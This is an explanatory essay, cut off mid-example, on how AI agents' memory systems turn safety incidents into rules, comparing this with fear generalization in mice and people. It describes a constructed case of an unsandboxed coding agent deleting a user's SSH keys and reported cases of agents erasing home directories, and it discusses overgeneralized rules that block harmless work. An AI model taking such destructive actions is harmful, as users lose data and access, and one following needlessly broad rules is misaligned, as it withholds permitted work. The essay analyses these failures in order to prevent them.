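# What is lost when an AI agent turns safety incidents into general rules

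## From one incident to a general rule

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, and sending messages. Agents sometimes make harmful mistakes. Developers increasingly have a model review the records of past runs and write short general lessons, which agents then read as instructions in later runs. Engineers often call this step consolidation, by analogy with the slow reorganization by which a brain turns new memories into lasting ones. But a single event supports many different lessons, and most of them are wrong in some situations.

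In a constructed example, Dana, a developer whose disk is nearly full, tells a coding agent on a Friday afternoon to clear out the temporary files. The agent runs under Dana's own account with no sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch), so it can delete anything Dana can. It empties `/tmp`, the system's directory for temporary files, then looks for more to delete by listing the hidden folders in the home directory that nobody has changed for a year. One of them is `/home/dana/.ssh`, which holds SSH keys, the secret files that prove to a remote server who is logging in. Dana used the keys that morning, but the folder still looks old because reading a key does not alter it. Because the folder is hidden and has gone unchanged for so long, the agent concludes that an uninstalled program left it behind, and deletes it. The nightly backup skips hidden folders, so there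 is no copy, and Dana cannot reach the company's servers until a colleague installs new keys on Monday.

An incident is an event like this one, in which an agent's action caused harm or nearly did. An episode is the record of that particular run, including the instruction, the path, the permissions, the missing backup, the day, and the mistaken belief. A rule is a general statement, drawn from one or more episodes, of what the agent should or should not do. A model could plausibly write the following three rules after reading the log.

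The rule "Never delete files" would have saved the keys, but it would also have stopped the agent from emptying `/tmp`, as Dana asked, and from removing duplicate downloads later. It also wouldn't prevent harm done without deleting files, such as overwriting a key with an empty file, which would lock Dana out too.

The rule "Never delete .ssh" has almost no downside, since it gets in the way only when someone wants to retire old keys. But it protects only the folder it names. The same home directory may contain `.gnupg`, which holds encryption keys, and `.aws`, which holds cloud credentials. Both are hidden and can go unchanged for a long time, so the same bad inference would lead an agent to delete them too.

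"Delete only inside the temporary directory" is the best of these rules, and probably what a careful engineer would write first. It permits most of the task but blocks some harmless clean-up elsewhere, such as deleting old build output in a project folder. It doesn't protect valuable files inside the temporary directory, such as the only copy of a set of keys that Dana put there while moving them to a new machine. It also works only if the agent knows which directory is the temporary one.

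That last assumption has failed in practice. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this most commonly happened when the agent was running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path to the user's home directory, to set up a temporary directory, and deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake. An agent could have the third rule in its instructions, proceed as if it were obeying it, and still erase the user's files this way. The cause was different in an earlier case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis that the command named three project folders and then, at the end, the shorthand for the entire home directory.

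There are at least three ways to lose the same keys: a wrong guess about what is temporary, a variable with the wrong value, and a stray item in a list. A rule drawn from one of them may not cover the others. The three short rules also don't address the cause of Dana's loss, which was that the agent inferred from a folder's age that nobody needed it, without looking inside or checking for a backup. The rule "Before deleting anything outside `/tmp`, find out what it is and whether a copy exists" would protect `.gnupg` and still let the agent delete old build output. But a model needs details that the short rules leave out in order to write it.

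### How a run becomes an instruction

A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless the surrounding software supplies it. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle of an agent that works indefinitely. An event wakes the agent, which works inside a session (the transcript of its messages and tool calls), saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Dana's session would contain the instruction, every command and whatever reasoning the software logs. It might well not show that the backup was missing, because the agent never looked for one.

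Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, describe what happens next with three operations on a memory $M$. The first is formation:

$$M^{\text{form}}_{t+1} = F(M_t, \phi_t)$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the material from the run (tool outputs, reasoning, feedback), and $F$ extracts whatever looks useful for the future. In practice $F$ is often a model prompted for lessons. Some loss is intended, because $F$ is meant to avoid storing the whole history word for word. The second operation, evolution, $M_{t+1} = E(M^{\text{form}}_{t+1})$, merges redundant entries, resolves conflicts and discards entries that seem to be of little use. If the memory already contains "ask before deleting files in shared folders", merging that with a lesson about `.ssh` could easily produce the true but nearly useless rule "be careful when deleting files".

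The third operation, retrieval, picks out what the agent will see when it next has to act:

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

The agent's action $a_t$ depends on its current observation $o_t$, the task $Q$ and the retrieved text $m_t$, which software usually places in the prompt. If $R$ returns only "never delete .ssh", the incident affects the next decision only through those three words, and if $R$ returns nothing, the incident has no effect on that decision.

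None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any prompt. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses the difference between storing notes and changing weights. In Reflexion and Voyager, two well-known agent designs that store written reflections and reusable code respectively, the same frozen model reads the notes every time. The paper argues that durable, context-independent rules belong in weights or some other learned component, though it acknowledges that external stores are easier to deploy and control. Dana can open a text file, find a bad rule and delete it. A lesson in the weights needs no retrieval, but it is harder to inspect or remove. Some systems do store ordinary sessions in weights. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) presents a network that converts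 them into a small set of additional weights in a single pass.

### Anthropic's dreaming

Anthropic's "dreaming" feature is the best-documented commercial version of the text-based loop. The company announced it at a developer conference on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, finds patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the memories accordingly. Developers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them.

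According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, a dream takes as input one existing memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts. A model reads them, usually for minutes to a few hours, and writes a new, separate memory store. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. The dream never modifies or deletes its inputs, and transcripts persist until the developer deletes them. So the original episode survives, and a developer who dislikes the new store can discard it and go back to the old one. The feature is still a research preview.

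Anthropic's memory system also keeps a history of edits. The company's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session a memory came from, and its *Using agent memory* says that every change creates a permanent version that developers can restore.

One experiment shows why it helps to keep the transcripts. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers a set of tests of Claude's memory, which 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes in detail. In the video game Pokémon Red, Claude wrote a note that put a landmark on the wrong side of a mountain. Because it relied on the note, it fell back to an earlier road three times and never reached the next city. The researchers then ran a dream on the same notes, in which Claude compared them with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note,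 it got through. This is a single case from a game, but a false note such as "hidden folders unchanged for a year are leftovers" can be corrected in the same way, provided that the transcript still exists and the dream includes it.

Keeping the transcript helps less when an agent is about to act. The agent starts from the memory store, so when it comes across `.gnupg` it sees the rule, but it may have no reason to open the transcript of Dana's Friday incident.

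Two of the defaults also suit safety incidents poorly. First, dreaming looks for patterns, but a serious incident may happen only once. The documentation's sample instruction is to focus on coding style and "ignore one-off debugging notes", which is sensible for coding preferences but could lead the model to leave out the SSH deletion. Second, dreaming replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. If a later run frees two gigabytes by deleting an old hidden folder and nobody complains, a reassuring note about that run could replace the one about the SSH deletion.

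Anthropic tested what happens when an agent records only its failures. On the benchmark, Claude answers a series of database questions, learns the correct answer after each, and may leave itself a note. 机器之心 reports that Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures. This result concerns answering questions correctly and may not hold for safety. But a collection of incident reports also records only failures, so it contains no examples of deletions that went fine.

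The figures from Anthropic's customers also measure task performance. Harvey, a legal AI company, saw task completion rise about sixfold in its tests with dreaming, and the retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with the underlying memory feature. Neither figure measures how often a remembered rule prevented harm, or how often one stopped an agent from doing something safe.

### The fast store and the slow learner

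The comparison with the brain comes from a theory called complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues published in 1995. It builds on the psychologist Endel Tulving's 1972 distinction between memory for events, with their time and place, and memory for facts alone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, summarizes the theory as saying that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores the details of particular events, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns general patterns.

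Having both solves a problem that also appears in artificial neural networks. A network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same connections, so changing those connections a lot to learn one new thing quickly damages what they already held. The solution is to store the new event somewhere else at once, then feed it to the slow learner a little at a time, mixed with other material. Replay is the candidate mechanism. During sleep and quiet rest, hippocampal cells that were active during an experience fire again in sequence, much faster than the first time. On this theory, each repetition adjusts the neocortex slightly, so it gradually learns what many events have in common, and details that belonged to only one event tend to be lost.

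The slow learner therefore generalizes well and loses particulars for the same reason. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* describes the fast store as "lossless but unintegrated" and the slow one as "integrated but lossy". "Lossless" overstates how much detail the hippocampus keeps, but it is about right for a transcript.

Builders of agents borrow the theory because they face a similar problem. An agent can easily consult short rules before every action, but they leave out details recorded faithfully in transcripts, which are too long and scattered to consult each time. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) copies the theory's arrangement closely, with a searchable store of episodes, a graph of general relationships, and an offline "sleep phase" that merges redundant records.

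It is unclear how far the analogy holds, and people who use it disagree about which part of an agent corresponds to the neocortex. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats the model's weights as the neocortex, the prompt as the fast store, and further training as consolidation. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* makes a similar division, which would mean that a dream only tidies the fast store. *Always-On Agents* adds that an agent's memory of an event and its general rules are often the same kind of text entry, distinguished only by a tag. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean commentary on Anthropic's experiments, cautions that the comparison with sleep is an aid to explanation and that none of the experiments' results show agents remembering as brains do.

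The difference that matters most for safety is probably one of pace. In the theory, general knowledge forms gradually, from many events interleaved. An agent can write "never delete .ssh" minutes after a single event, with no ordinary clean-ups mixed in. There is a decent reason for the hurry, since nobody wants to wait for a dozen lost key folders. But it means that the brain's way of sorting the general from the accidental is missing, and something else has to do that work at each step between the incident and the next decision:

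1. Someone or something records the incident. A bare transcript of Dana's session may omit the backup that did not exist.
2. A model chooses which details to keep. The Friday is an accident, while the folder's apparent age is what misled the agent. Animals and people face this problem as well, and their fear memories can lose the context in which the harm occurred.
3. The model writes the rule, with or without the circumstances in which it holds.
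4. The rule has to fit what the agent already knows, including, perhaps, a standing instruction to keep the disk from filling up.
5. Later runs bring new lessons, and a model rewrites the old ones to accommodate them. Experiments with agents have found that repeated rewriting can itself damage a lesson.
6. On some later day an agent is about to delete a folder, and the software must determine whether the rule applies and what it may do: block the command, ask Dana, or merely add a warning to the prompt.

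## How memories of harm lose their context in animals and people

Neuroscientists usually study memories of harm with a procedure called contextual fear conditioning. An experimenter puts a mouse in an unfamiliar box, lets it explore for a few minutes, shocks its feet through the metal floor, and returns it to its home cage. Later the experimenter puts the mouse back in the box without shocking it and measures how much of the time it freezes, which mice do when frightened. Freezing there shows that the mouse remembers the shock. To learn whether mice also remember where the shock happened, the experimenter tests them in a different box, where they have never been shocked.

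Yokoyama and Matsuo (2016), in *Loss of Ensemble Segregation in Dentate Gyrus, but not in Somatosensory Cortex*, shocked mice three times in a rectangular box with white walls and a steel grid floor. They then tested the mice either in that box or in a cylindrical one with checkered walls and a flat plastic floor. Each group of 12 or 13 mice took only one test, so no mouse could learn from an earlier test that a box was safe. One day after the shocks, mice froze significantly more in the box where they had been shocked. After nine days, they froze a great deal in both boxes, and the difference was no longer significant. Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, got the same result with delays of 2 and 14 days.

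The mice stayed afraid, but the fear's tie to a particular place weakened. They went from something like "this box is dangerous" to "boxes are dangerous". An overgeneralized rule like this has lost its applicability conditions (the circumstances under which it holds), so it is applied where it should not be.

After nine days, the mice could probably still feel that the boxes had different floors, but this no longer limited their fear to the box where they had been shocked. Yokoyama and Matsuo marked the brain cells that were active during the shocks and checked which of them became active again during the test. In the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, the pattern still differed between the two boxes after nine days. In the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, the cells from the shock were active in the new box less often than expected by chance on the first day, as if the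 two boxes had separate sets of cells. By the ninth day, that separation was gone.

Besides elapsed time, a visit to a similar place soon after the harm can also make a memory lose its context. Fujinaka, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of context exposure after fear learning on memory generalization in mice*, let mice get used to two similar boxes, then shocked them once in one. Some of the mice visited the other box three or six hours later without being shocked. The next day they froze about equally in both. Mice that made their visits a day after the shock still told the boxes apart when tested again. The effect also disappeared when the second box was very unlike the first.

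The visit was a harmless comparison case, an episode much like the incident but without the harm, so one might have expected it to teach the mouse that the second box was safe. Fujinaka and colleagues think it had the opposite effect because the memory of the shock was still consolidating during the visit.

### Three theories of where the detail goes

Researchers disagree about what happens in the brain during those days. According to standard consolidation theory, the oldest of the main accounts, the hippocampus holds a new memory temporarily while the neocortex gradually acquires it. The animal or person can then recall the event without the hippocampus. The theory explains why people with hippocampal damage often lose recent memories but keep old ones.

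There is good evidence in animals for some handover of memories from the hippocampus to the cortex. *Temporal Flexibility of Systems Consolidation and the Synaptic Occupancy/Reset Theory (SORT)* (Quillfeldt, 2019) describes experiments in which Quillfeldt's laboratory used a drug to silence one brain region at a time during a memory test. Silencing the hippocampus blocked a fear memory at 1, 20 and 35 days after training, but not at 45 days. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, blocked it only at 45 days.

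In the simplest form of the standard theory, though, the neocortex ends up with the same memory that the hippocampus started with, so there is no particular reason for the memory to lose its context. The theory also doesn't fit some findings. Park and Kaang (2026), in *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory*, recount that hippocampal damage also makes old memories less accurate, which led Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch to propose multiple trace theory in 1997. In their theory, a detailed memory needs the hippocampus for as long as it lasts, and the neocortex supports only a more general version. A mouse that freezes in the wrong box would be relying on the general version. Nadel and Moscovitch also proposed that each recall adds another trace in the hippocampus, so an old, often-recalled memory has many traces. Quillfeldt remarks that nobody had really tested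 this idea.

Trace transformation theory, which grew out of multiple trace theory around 2010, focuses more on how the memory changes. In this theory, the neocortical version is a new, simplified memory that keeps the gist of the event but loses most of its setting. It can exist alongside the detailed memory, and the circumstances of recall help determine which one guides behavior. Golbabaei and colleagues interpret the theory as allowing the hippocampal trace to change too.

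*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* uses the term semanticization for the conversion of memories into a more abstract form, in which the memory of an event becomes general knowledge without the time, place and particulars. A year later, Dana might shorten the story of the lost keys from "on a Friday it deleted a hidden folder that the backup had skipped" to "agents delete things you need". The second version isn't false, but nobody could tell from it what to check.

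The evidence doesn't settle which theory is right. In some studies, researchers damaged the hippocampus more than a week after training and the rats still showed the fear. In others, the rats lost old memories along with new ones. Quillfeldt suggests that the conflict comes partly from the methods, because a permanent lesion can have different effects from a drug that wears off. How long the hippocampus is involved in recall also depends on what happens after training. In his laboratory's experiments, its involvement ended sooner when animals were given a series of new things to learn after the shock, and lasted longer when they were returned a few times to the original box without a shock.

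Anyone who borrows these theories to design an agent needs to know whether the detailed record itself deteriorates. An intact original might still exist if detail disappears only when the brain builds the general version, but if the original also loses detail, the animal has no precise memory to go back to.

### Following a single trace

An ordinary fear memory involves cells in many brain regions, so researchers can't tell from a mouse's freezing which region's memory trace has changed. Golbabaei and colleagues avoided this problem by creating artificial memories that depended mainly on cells in one chosen region.

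The researchers first injected a virus into the dentate gyrus of mice. The virus carried a gene that makes a cell respond to blue light, and a drug in the mice's food kept the gene switched off. The researchers then removed the drug and put each mouse in box A. The cells that were active there became sensitive to light, which tagged them as the mouse's trace of box A. Afterward, the researchers put the drug back in the food so that no more cells would be tagged.

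Two days later they put the mouse in a different box, C, and shocked it while shining blue light on the tagged cells, so it was, in effect, partly recalling A during the shock. They tested it either 2 or 14 days later in A and in another box, B. The mouse had never been shocked in either one, so any fear of A had to come from the tagged cells. As a check, they shocked other mice in C without the light, and these froze in neither A nor B.

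After 2 days, mice with tagged dentate gyrus cells froze much more in box A than in box B. After 14 days, they froze in both. The researchers then repeated the procedure with cells in the prelimbic cortex, a frontal region that helps consolidate fear memories. Those mice froze in both boxes after 2 days and after 14 days.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether new neurons cause the blurring. The dentate gyrus is unusual because it keeps producing neurons in adulthood, and these connect with existing cells. Two weeks before the tagging, the researchers irradiated the hippocampus, which cut the production of new neurons by about 80%. When they tested these mice 14 days after the shock, those with tagged dentate gyrus cells still froze in A and not in B. The irradiation did not affect the cortical trace.

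| Where the tagged cells were | After 2 days | After 14 days | After 14 days, with few new neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentate gyrus (hippocampus) | Froze mainly in A | Froze in A and B | Froze in A, not in B |
| Prelimbic cortex | Froze in A and B | Froze in A and B | Froze in A and B |

The precise trace seems to blur in place, and an imprecise one seems to be available in the cortex almost from the start. The experiment did not examine how new neurons blur the precise trace, but the group's earlier work suggests an answer. New neurons connect to cells in the trace and change the wiring around them. Cells further along the circuit then receive less inhibition and excite each other more strongly, so they fire in situations that merely resemble the original.

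Irradiation also causes inflammation and can make animals ill, so it might have affected memory in some other way. Golbabaei and colleagues reply that irradiation left the cortical trace unchanged, that illness is unlikely to make a mouse discriminate better, and that more selective methods of suppressing new neurons have had similar effects. However, I wouldn't rely on the exact dividing line between the two regions.

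The blue light aimed at the hippocampus probably activated the cortex as well. The tag fades after about two weeks, so the method cannot follow a memory trace for longer.

Park and Kaang attribute generalized fear to the spread of the memory from the hippocampus to the cortex, not to changes confined to the hippocampus. A review of research on fear-related disorders, *Mapping memory at scale*, cites evidence that a memory can become more specific as the cells in its dentate gyrus trace turn over. Results in people also conflict. Dandolo and Schwabe (2018), in *Time-dependent memory transformation along the hippocampal anterior–posterior axis*, found that detailed memories depend on the front of the hippocampus and that the back holds more gist-like memories later. The imaging studies that Golbabaei and colleagues cite place gist-like memories at the front instead. Both sets of results involve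 change within the hippocampus.

### How overlapping codes spread fear

A computer simulation shows how the cortical explanation could work. In *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, Werne, Chadwick and Seriès (2026) built a neural network with modules for the hippocampus, the neocortex and the amygdala, which is central to fear. They described each box with 50 features. The hippocampal module represents each box with only 4% of its cells, so two boxes share many cells only if they are extremely similar. The cortical module uses more cells per box, and different boxes share more of them.

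During simulated sleep, the hippocampal module replays recently stored boxes. Each replay strengthens the cortical version of a box and connects it to the cells in the amygdala module that encode the fear. At first the network recognizes boxes through the hippocampal module and shows fear only in the shock box. But new learning overwrites the hippocampal traces, which become unreliable after about ten days, and recall then depends on the cortex. A box that resembles the shock box now activates part of the shock box's cortical code, which activates part of the fear. Over the days, fear of the similar box rises, while fear of the shock box does not change and a very different box produces none.

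That matches the behavior of the mice well, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is right, because Werne and colleagues designed the network to have sparse codes in one module and overlapping codes in the other. Their cortical explanation also leaves out the blurring that Golbabaei and colleagues observed within the hippocampus, which could be happening alongside the cortical process.

The network also learns that a box has become safe, but this learning carries over to other boxes less readily than fear does. Cells that promote fear could become active again in a box that shared only half of the original's features, while cells that inhibit fear needed a box that shared more than 80% of them. Werne and colleagues chose the settings to produce this asymmetry because real animals often become afraid again when they leave the place where they learned that they were safe.

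### The snake and the forest

People can forget the setting of an unpleasant event in much less than nine days. Victims of armed attacks often remember the weapon vividly and the rest of the scene poorly. Psychologists reproduce this effect with pictures. In *Sleep promotes lasting changes in selective memory for emotional scenes*, Payne, Chambers and Kensinger (2012) showed 44 students 64 scenes for five seconds each. Half contained an unpleasant object, such as a snake or a crashed car, on an ordinary background, such as a forest or a street. The rest had a neutral object, such as a chipmunk or an intact car. A day later the students took a surprise memory test that showed the objects and backgrounds separately.

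Participants recognized unpleasant objects better than neutral ones, but they recognized the backgrounds of unpleasant objects worse than those of neutral ones. Researchers call this the emotional memory trade-off. It is already present after half an hour, probably partly because people look at the unpleasant object, such as a snake, and not at the trees behind it. Later consolidation cannot restore a background that a person never took in.

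Sleep may then widen the gap. In an earlier experiment, *Sleep preferentially enhances memory for emotional components of scenes* (2008), people who stayed awake for 12 hours forgot both the object and the background of an unpleasant scene, while those who slept remembered the object but forgot the background. Sleep might have helped only because sleepers have fewer new experiences to disturb a memory, so in the 2012 study Payne and colleagues gave everyone the same amount of sleep and varied only its timing. Students who slept soon after seeing the pictures remembered the unpleasant objects better, and their backgrounds worse, than students who first spent a day awake. The timing made no difference for neutral scenes.

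Larger and later studies support only part of this. *Sleep preferentially consolidates negative aspects of human memory* (Denis, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) tested 280 adults aged 18 to 59 online. Sleep widened the trade-off for unpleasant scenes by helping people remember the objects, but the effect was small. Memory for the backgrounds did not differ significantly between people who slept and those who stayed awake. In a second experiment, with 264 people and pleasant objects, sleep had no effect on the trade-off.

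Cox, van Bronkhorst and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep selectively stabilizes contextual aspects of negative memories*, found nearly the reverse of the 2012 result. They showed 71 people pictures on the left or right of a screen and later asked which side each had been on. Over 12 hours awake, accuracy for unpleasant pictures fell by 11 percentage points. Over a night's sleep it did not fall, though accuracy for neutral pictures did. Each person saw all the unpleasant pictures on the same side, and most people noticed, but the researchers' checks indicate that guessing from this pattern does not explain the result. A side of the screen is also a simpler kind of context than a forest, which may matter.

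Pooled results give little support to the broader idea that sleep favors emotional memories. *Recovery sleep after total sleep deprivation preserves neutral and enhances emotional declarative* (Cunningham, Denis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two meta-analyses that found no overall advantage for emotional material, *Preferential Consolidation of Emotional Memory During Sleep* (Lipinska, Stuart and colleagues, 2019) and one by Schäfer and colleagues. In one of them, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, the difference between emotional and neutral memories was larger after time awake. The task with objects and backgrounds has given more consistent results than most, but in Cunningham and colleagues' own experiment, people who napped after a sleepless night remembered unpleasant objects better without remembering anything else worse.

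The evidence for the trade-off itself is stronger than the evidence for the role of sleep. *Eye tracking evidence for the reinstatement of emotionally negative and neutral memories*, an experiment with 24 people that did not involve sleep, reproduced the trade-off with large effects on both objects and backgrounds. The trade-off varies with age. *Age-related positivity effect in emotional memory consolidation* reports that in older people it was stronger for pleasant objects than for unpleasant ones. The evidence suggests that people tend to remember the alarming part of a scene at the expense of its surroundings, and that sleep sometimes strengthens memory of the alarming part. There is only weak evidence that sleep also removes the surroundings from memory.

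### Gist and verbatim memory

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, people form two kinds of memory of an event in parallel. They form a verbatim memory of the exact details, such as the words of a sentence or the look of a particular car, and a gist memory of the meaning, such as "there was a car crash". Verbatim memories usually fade faster, and a person may then confidently recognize something that fits the gist but never happened.

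Fuzzy-trace theory holds that the gist of a memory is there from the beginning and outlasts the details, rather than being distilled later from stored details. The cortical traces in Golbabaei and colleagues' mice were imprecise after only two days, which fits the theory rather well, although the theory is about people and the experiment did not test it. Other work supports a gradual change of content. For instance, Krenz, Alink and colleagues (2023) conclude that the transformation of human memories over time is semantic.

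Payne and colleagues' test can partly separate the two kinds of memory. Students could answer that a picture was the same as one they had seen, similar to it, or new. A student who answered "similar" to the very car they had seen had kept the gist (a crashed car) but lost the verbatim detail (which car). Students remembered the backgrounds of unpleasant objects less well even when the researchers counted "similar" as correct, so in some cases they had forgotten that there was a street at all, not just which street it was.

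This matters for lessons from incidents because a gist can describe one part of an event precisely and leave out the rest, rather than cover the whole event in less detail. "The agent deleted the SSH keys" is a good gist of Dana's Friday, but it omits the folder's age, the missing backup and the full disk.

### When broad fear is worth having

Animals still benefit from generalizing. Yokoyama and Matsuo point out that an animal rarely meets exactly the same danger twice, so a fear that applied only to the original circumstances would be nearly useless. It would resemble an overspecific rule such as "never delete .ssh", which is tied to accidental features of the incident.

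Whether it pays to avoid a place depends on the chance of harm and on two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the place is dangerous, $H$ the cost of entering it if it is, and $C$ the cost of staying away if it is safe. Avoiding it is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Suppose an animal could visit each of 20 similar places once, and only one is dangerous. Let $H$ be the harm from visiting the dangerous place and $C$ the loss from avoiding a safe one. If $H$ is 1,000 times $C$, as it might be when the danger is a predator and avoiding a safe place means missing a meal, the animal does far better to avoid all 20 (losing $19C$) than none (losing $1{,}000C$). If $H$ is only ten times $C$, it loses nearly twice as much by avoiding all of them as by avoiding none. In both cases, an animal that remembers which place is dangerous loses nothing.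 Broad fear is therefore a good substitute for knowledge when the harm would be severe and the animal loses little by being cautious, but a poor one when the animal once knew which place was dangerous and has lost that knowledge.

Anxiety disorders show how much harm caution can do. People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) may react with intense fear to harmless things that resemble some part of what happened to them. One false alarm might be tolerable, but a person can have many in a day. Avoidance also keeps the fear going, because a person who never enters the feared place doesn't find out that it is safe. An agent's rule can persist in the same way, because when the rule blocks an action, the agent gets no evidence that the action would have been harmless.

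The mice in these experiments were healthy, so some spread of fear over time is normal. Researchers don't know exactly what turns it into a disorder, but sleep may contribute. Dolan's news report *Sleep may amplify negative memory bias in anxious youth* (2025) describes an experiment in which more anxious children were more likely to mistake new unpleasant images for similar ones they had seen, but only after a night's sleep. But shortening sleep in Werne and colleagues' network made it more prone to fear, because sleep in their model also prunes weak connections that would otherwise accumulate. Poor sleep after a trauma predicts PTSD, though it isn't clear whether it causes it. Some researchers have proposed keeping people awake after a trauma so that the memory consolidates less well.

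Exposure therapy, in which a person repeatedly meets what they fear without coming to harm, supplies some of the missing evidence. In Werne and colleagues' simulations, safe experience in four boxes, each sharing 80% of its features with the box where the shock occurred, reduced fear in a new box more than the same amount of safe experience in one. Boxes that were too similar to the original, or too different, helped less. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers set up the network, but several harmless comparison cases plausibly show the limits of a danger better than one does.

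### What carries over to software

An agent's transcript need not lose detail over time, and reading it does not alter it. Developers may delete old transcripts to save space or protect privacy, but they can choose to keep those that record incidents. A mouse cannot choose to preserve a memory in this way. If Golbabaei and colleagues are right, even the precise trace in its hippocampus changes during everyday life. Many researchers think some of this forgetting is useful, but it means the animal cannot go back to the original memory.

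Writing a rule also differs from consolidation in a brain because it changes no connections. When a model writes "never delete files", it drops the circumstances in a single step by leaving them out, and somebody can restore them by adding them to the sentence. This process doesn't depend on new neurons or sleep, so the time courses from the mouse experiments can't be used to predict how long an agent's lessons stay reliable. Training a lesson into a model's weights is closer to the biological case, because it changes connections that other knowledge depends on.

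The comparison may also hold for retrieval. Software often finds relevant notes by converting texts into lists of numbers and finding the most similar lists. A request to delete an old build folder could easily resemble the SSH incident closely enough to bring up the warning about it, much as a similar box activates part of the shock box's code in Werne and colleagues' network. If the warning includes the situations it applies to, the agent can still see that this request isn't one of them.

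The trade-off between objects and backgrounds suggests that an agent summarizing an incident might concentrate on the alarming part, such as the deleted keys, and leave out ordinary details such as the backup settings, though it is not evidence that agents do this. Language models learn from text written by people, who tend to report events this way. But a model does not sleep or feel fear, and it can reread the whole transcript before it writes. To test this, a researcher could give a model logs of incidents with known causes and check which details appear in the rules it writes.

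## Working out which details a rule needs

Even after rereading a whole transcript, a model has to choose which details to put in a rule. Dana's session contains hundreds, including the time, the path, the folder's age and the exact commands. A rule that included them all would apply only to that Friday afternoon, but without any of them it would be "never delete files".

A natural way to choose is to keep the details that predict the outcome and drop the rest. Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, call this predictive forgetting and propose that it is the purpose of consolidation in the neocortex. In their example, someone who has eaten at a restaurant benefits from remembering what predicts a good meal there and can forget the lighting.

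### Measuring what a detail predicts

Fountas and colleagues express the idea with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the average amount by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let $X$ be the full experience, $Y$ its outcome, and $Z$ what the memory keeps. Then $I(Y;Z)$ measures how well the memory predicts the outcome. $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ measures excess detail, which is how much the memory still reveals about the experience to someone who already knows the outcome. For example, a note that the keys disappeared on a Friday adds information about Dana's week but would not have helped anyone predict the loss.

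Excess detail matters because it limits how well a learner can be sure of doing on new cases:

$$\Delta \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+C}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the generalization gap, or how much worse the learner does on new cases than on the $n$ cases it learned from. $C$ measures how much the learned procedure for turning experiences into memories depends on those particular cases. The $\tilde{O}$ notation omits constants and slowly growing factors. A learner can therefore tighten the bound by collecting more cases or by storing less excess detail about each one.

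The bound covers only the gap, though. A learner that remembers nothing does equally badly on old and new cases, so it has no gap at all. Fountas and colleagues therefore count a change from memory $Z$ to memory $Z'$ as a consolidation step only if it meets two conditions:

$$I(X;Z'\mid Y)\le I(X;Z\mid Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;Z')\ge I(Y;Z)-\varepsilon$$

The new memory must hold no more excess detail than the old one and predict the outcome almost as well, losing at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

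In tests on five sets of images, a small network repeatedly revised the stored code for each image without seeing the image again. With this replay, recognition of new images improved and the gap narrowed. Another test suggests that replay matters most for large memories. Replay helped little when the memory had fewer than 64 dimensions, because there was no room for noise, and helped clearly with 256 or more. A transcript that records every command is about as large as a memory can be. None of the experiments involved safety or rules written in words.

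Fountas and colleagues also report that the revised codes carried more information about the outcome. A revision made without consulting the original can't add information, so the codes probably just became easier to use. That would also reduce the recognition errors the researchers used to calculate the amount of information.

Researchers dispute whether bounds of this kind explain much. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves one for neural networks and describes limiting the information as one way to control performance, though not a necessary one. In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) argue that mutual information between an input and its stored version is a poor guide to generalization, partly because any reversible scrambling leaves it unchanged. For example, a rule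 written in cipher contains as much information as the same rule in English but is much less useful to a reader.

The sample size $n$ is also a problem. Fountas and colleagues caution that their bound may describe small samples badly, and a developer with one incident has $n = 1$. So the formula guarantees nothing about a rule drawn from an incident log. The two conditions are still a useful test of which details to keep, and a small example shows what they require.

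### Eight deletions

Suppose an agent has deleted eight folders, and four of the deletions did harm. The log records three details about each.

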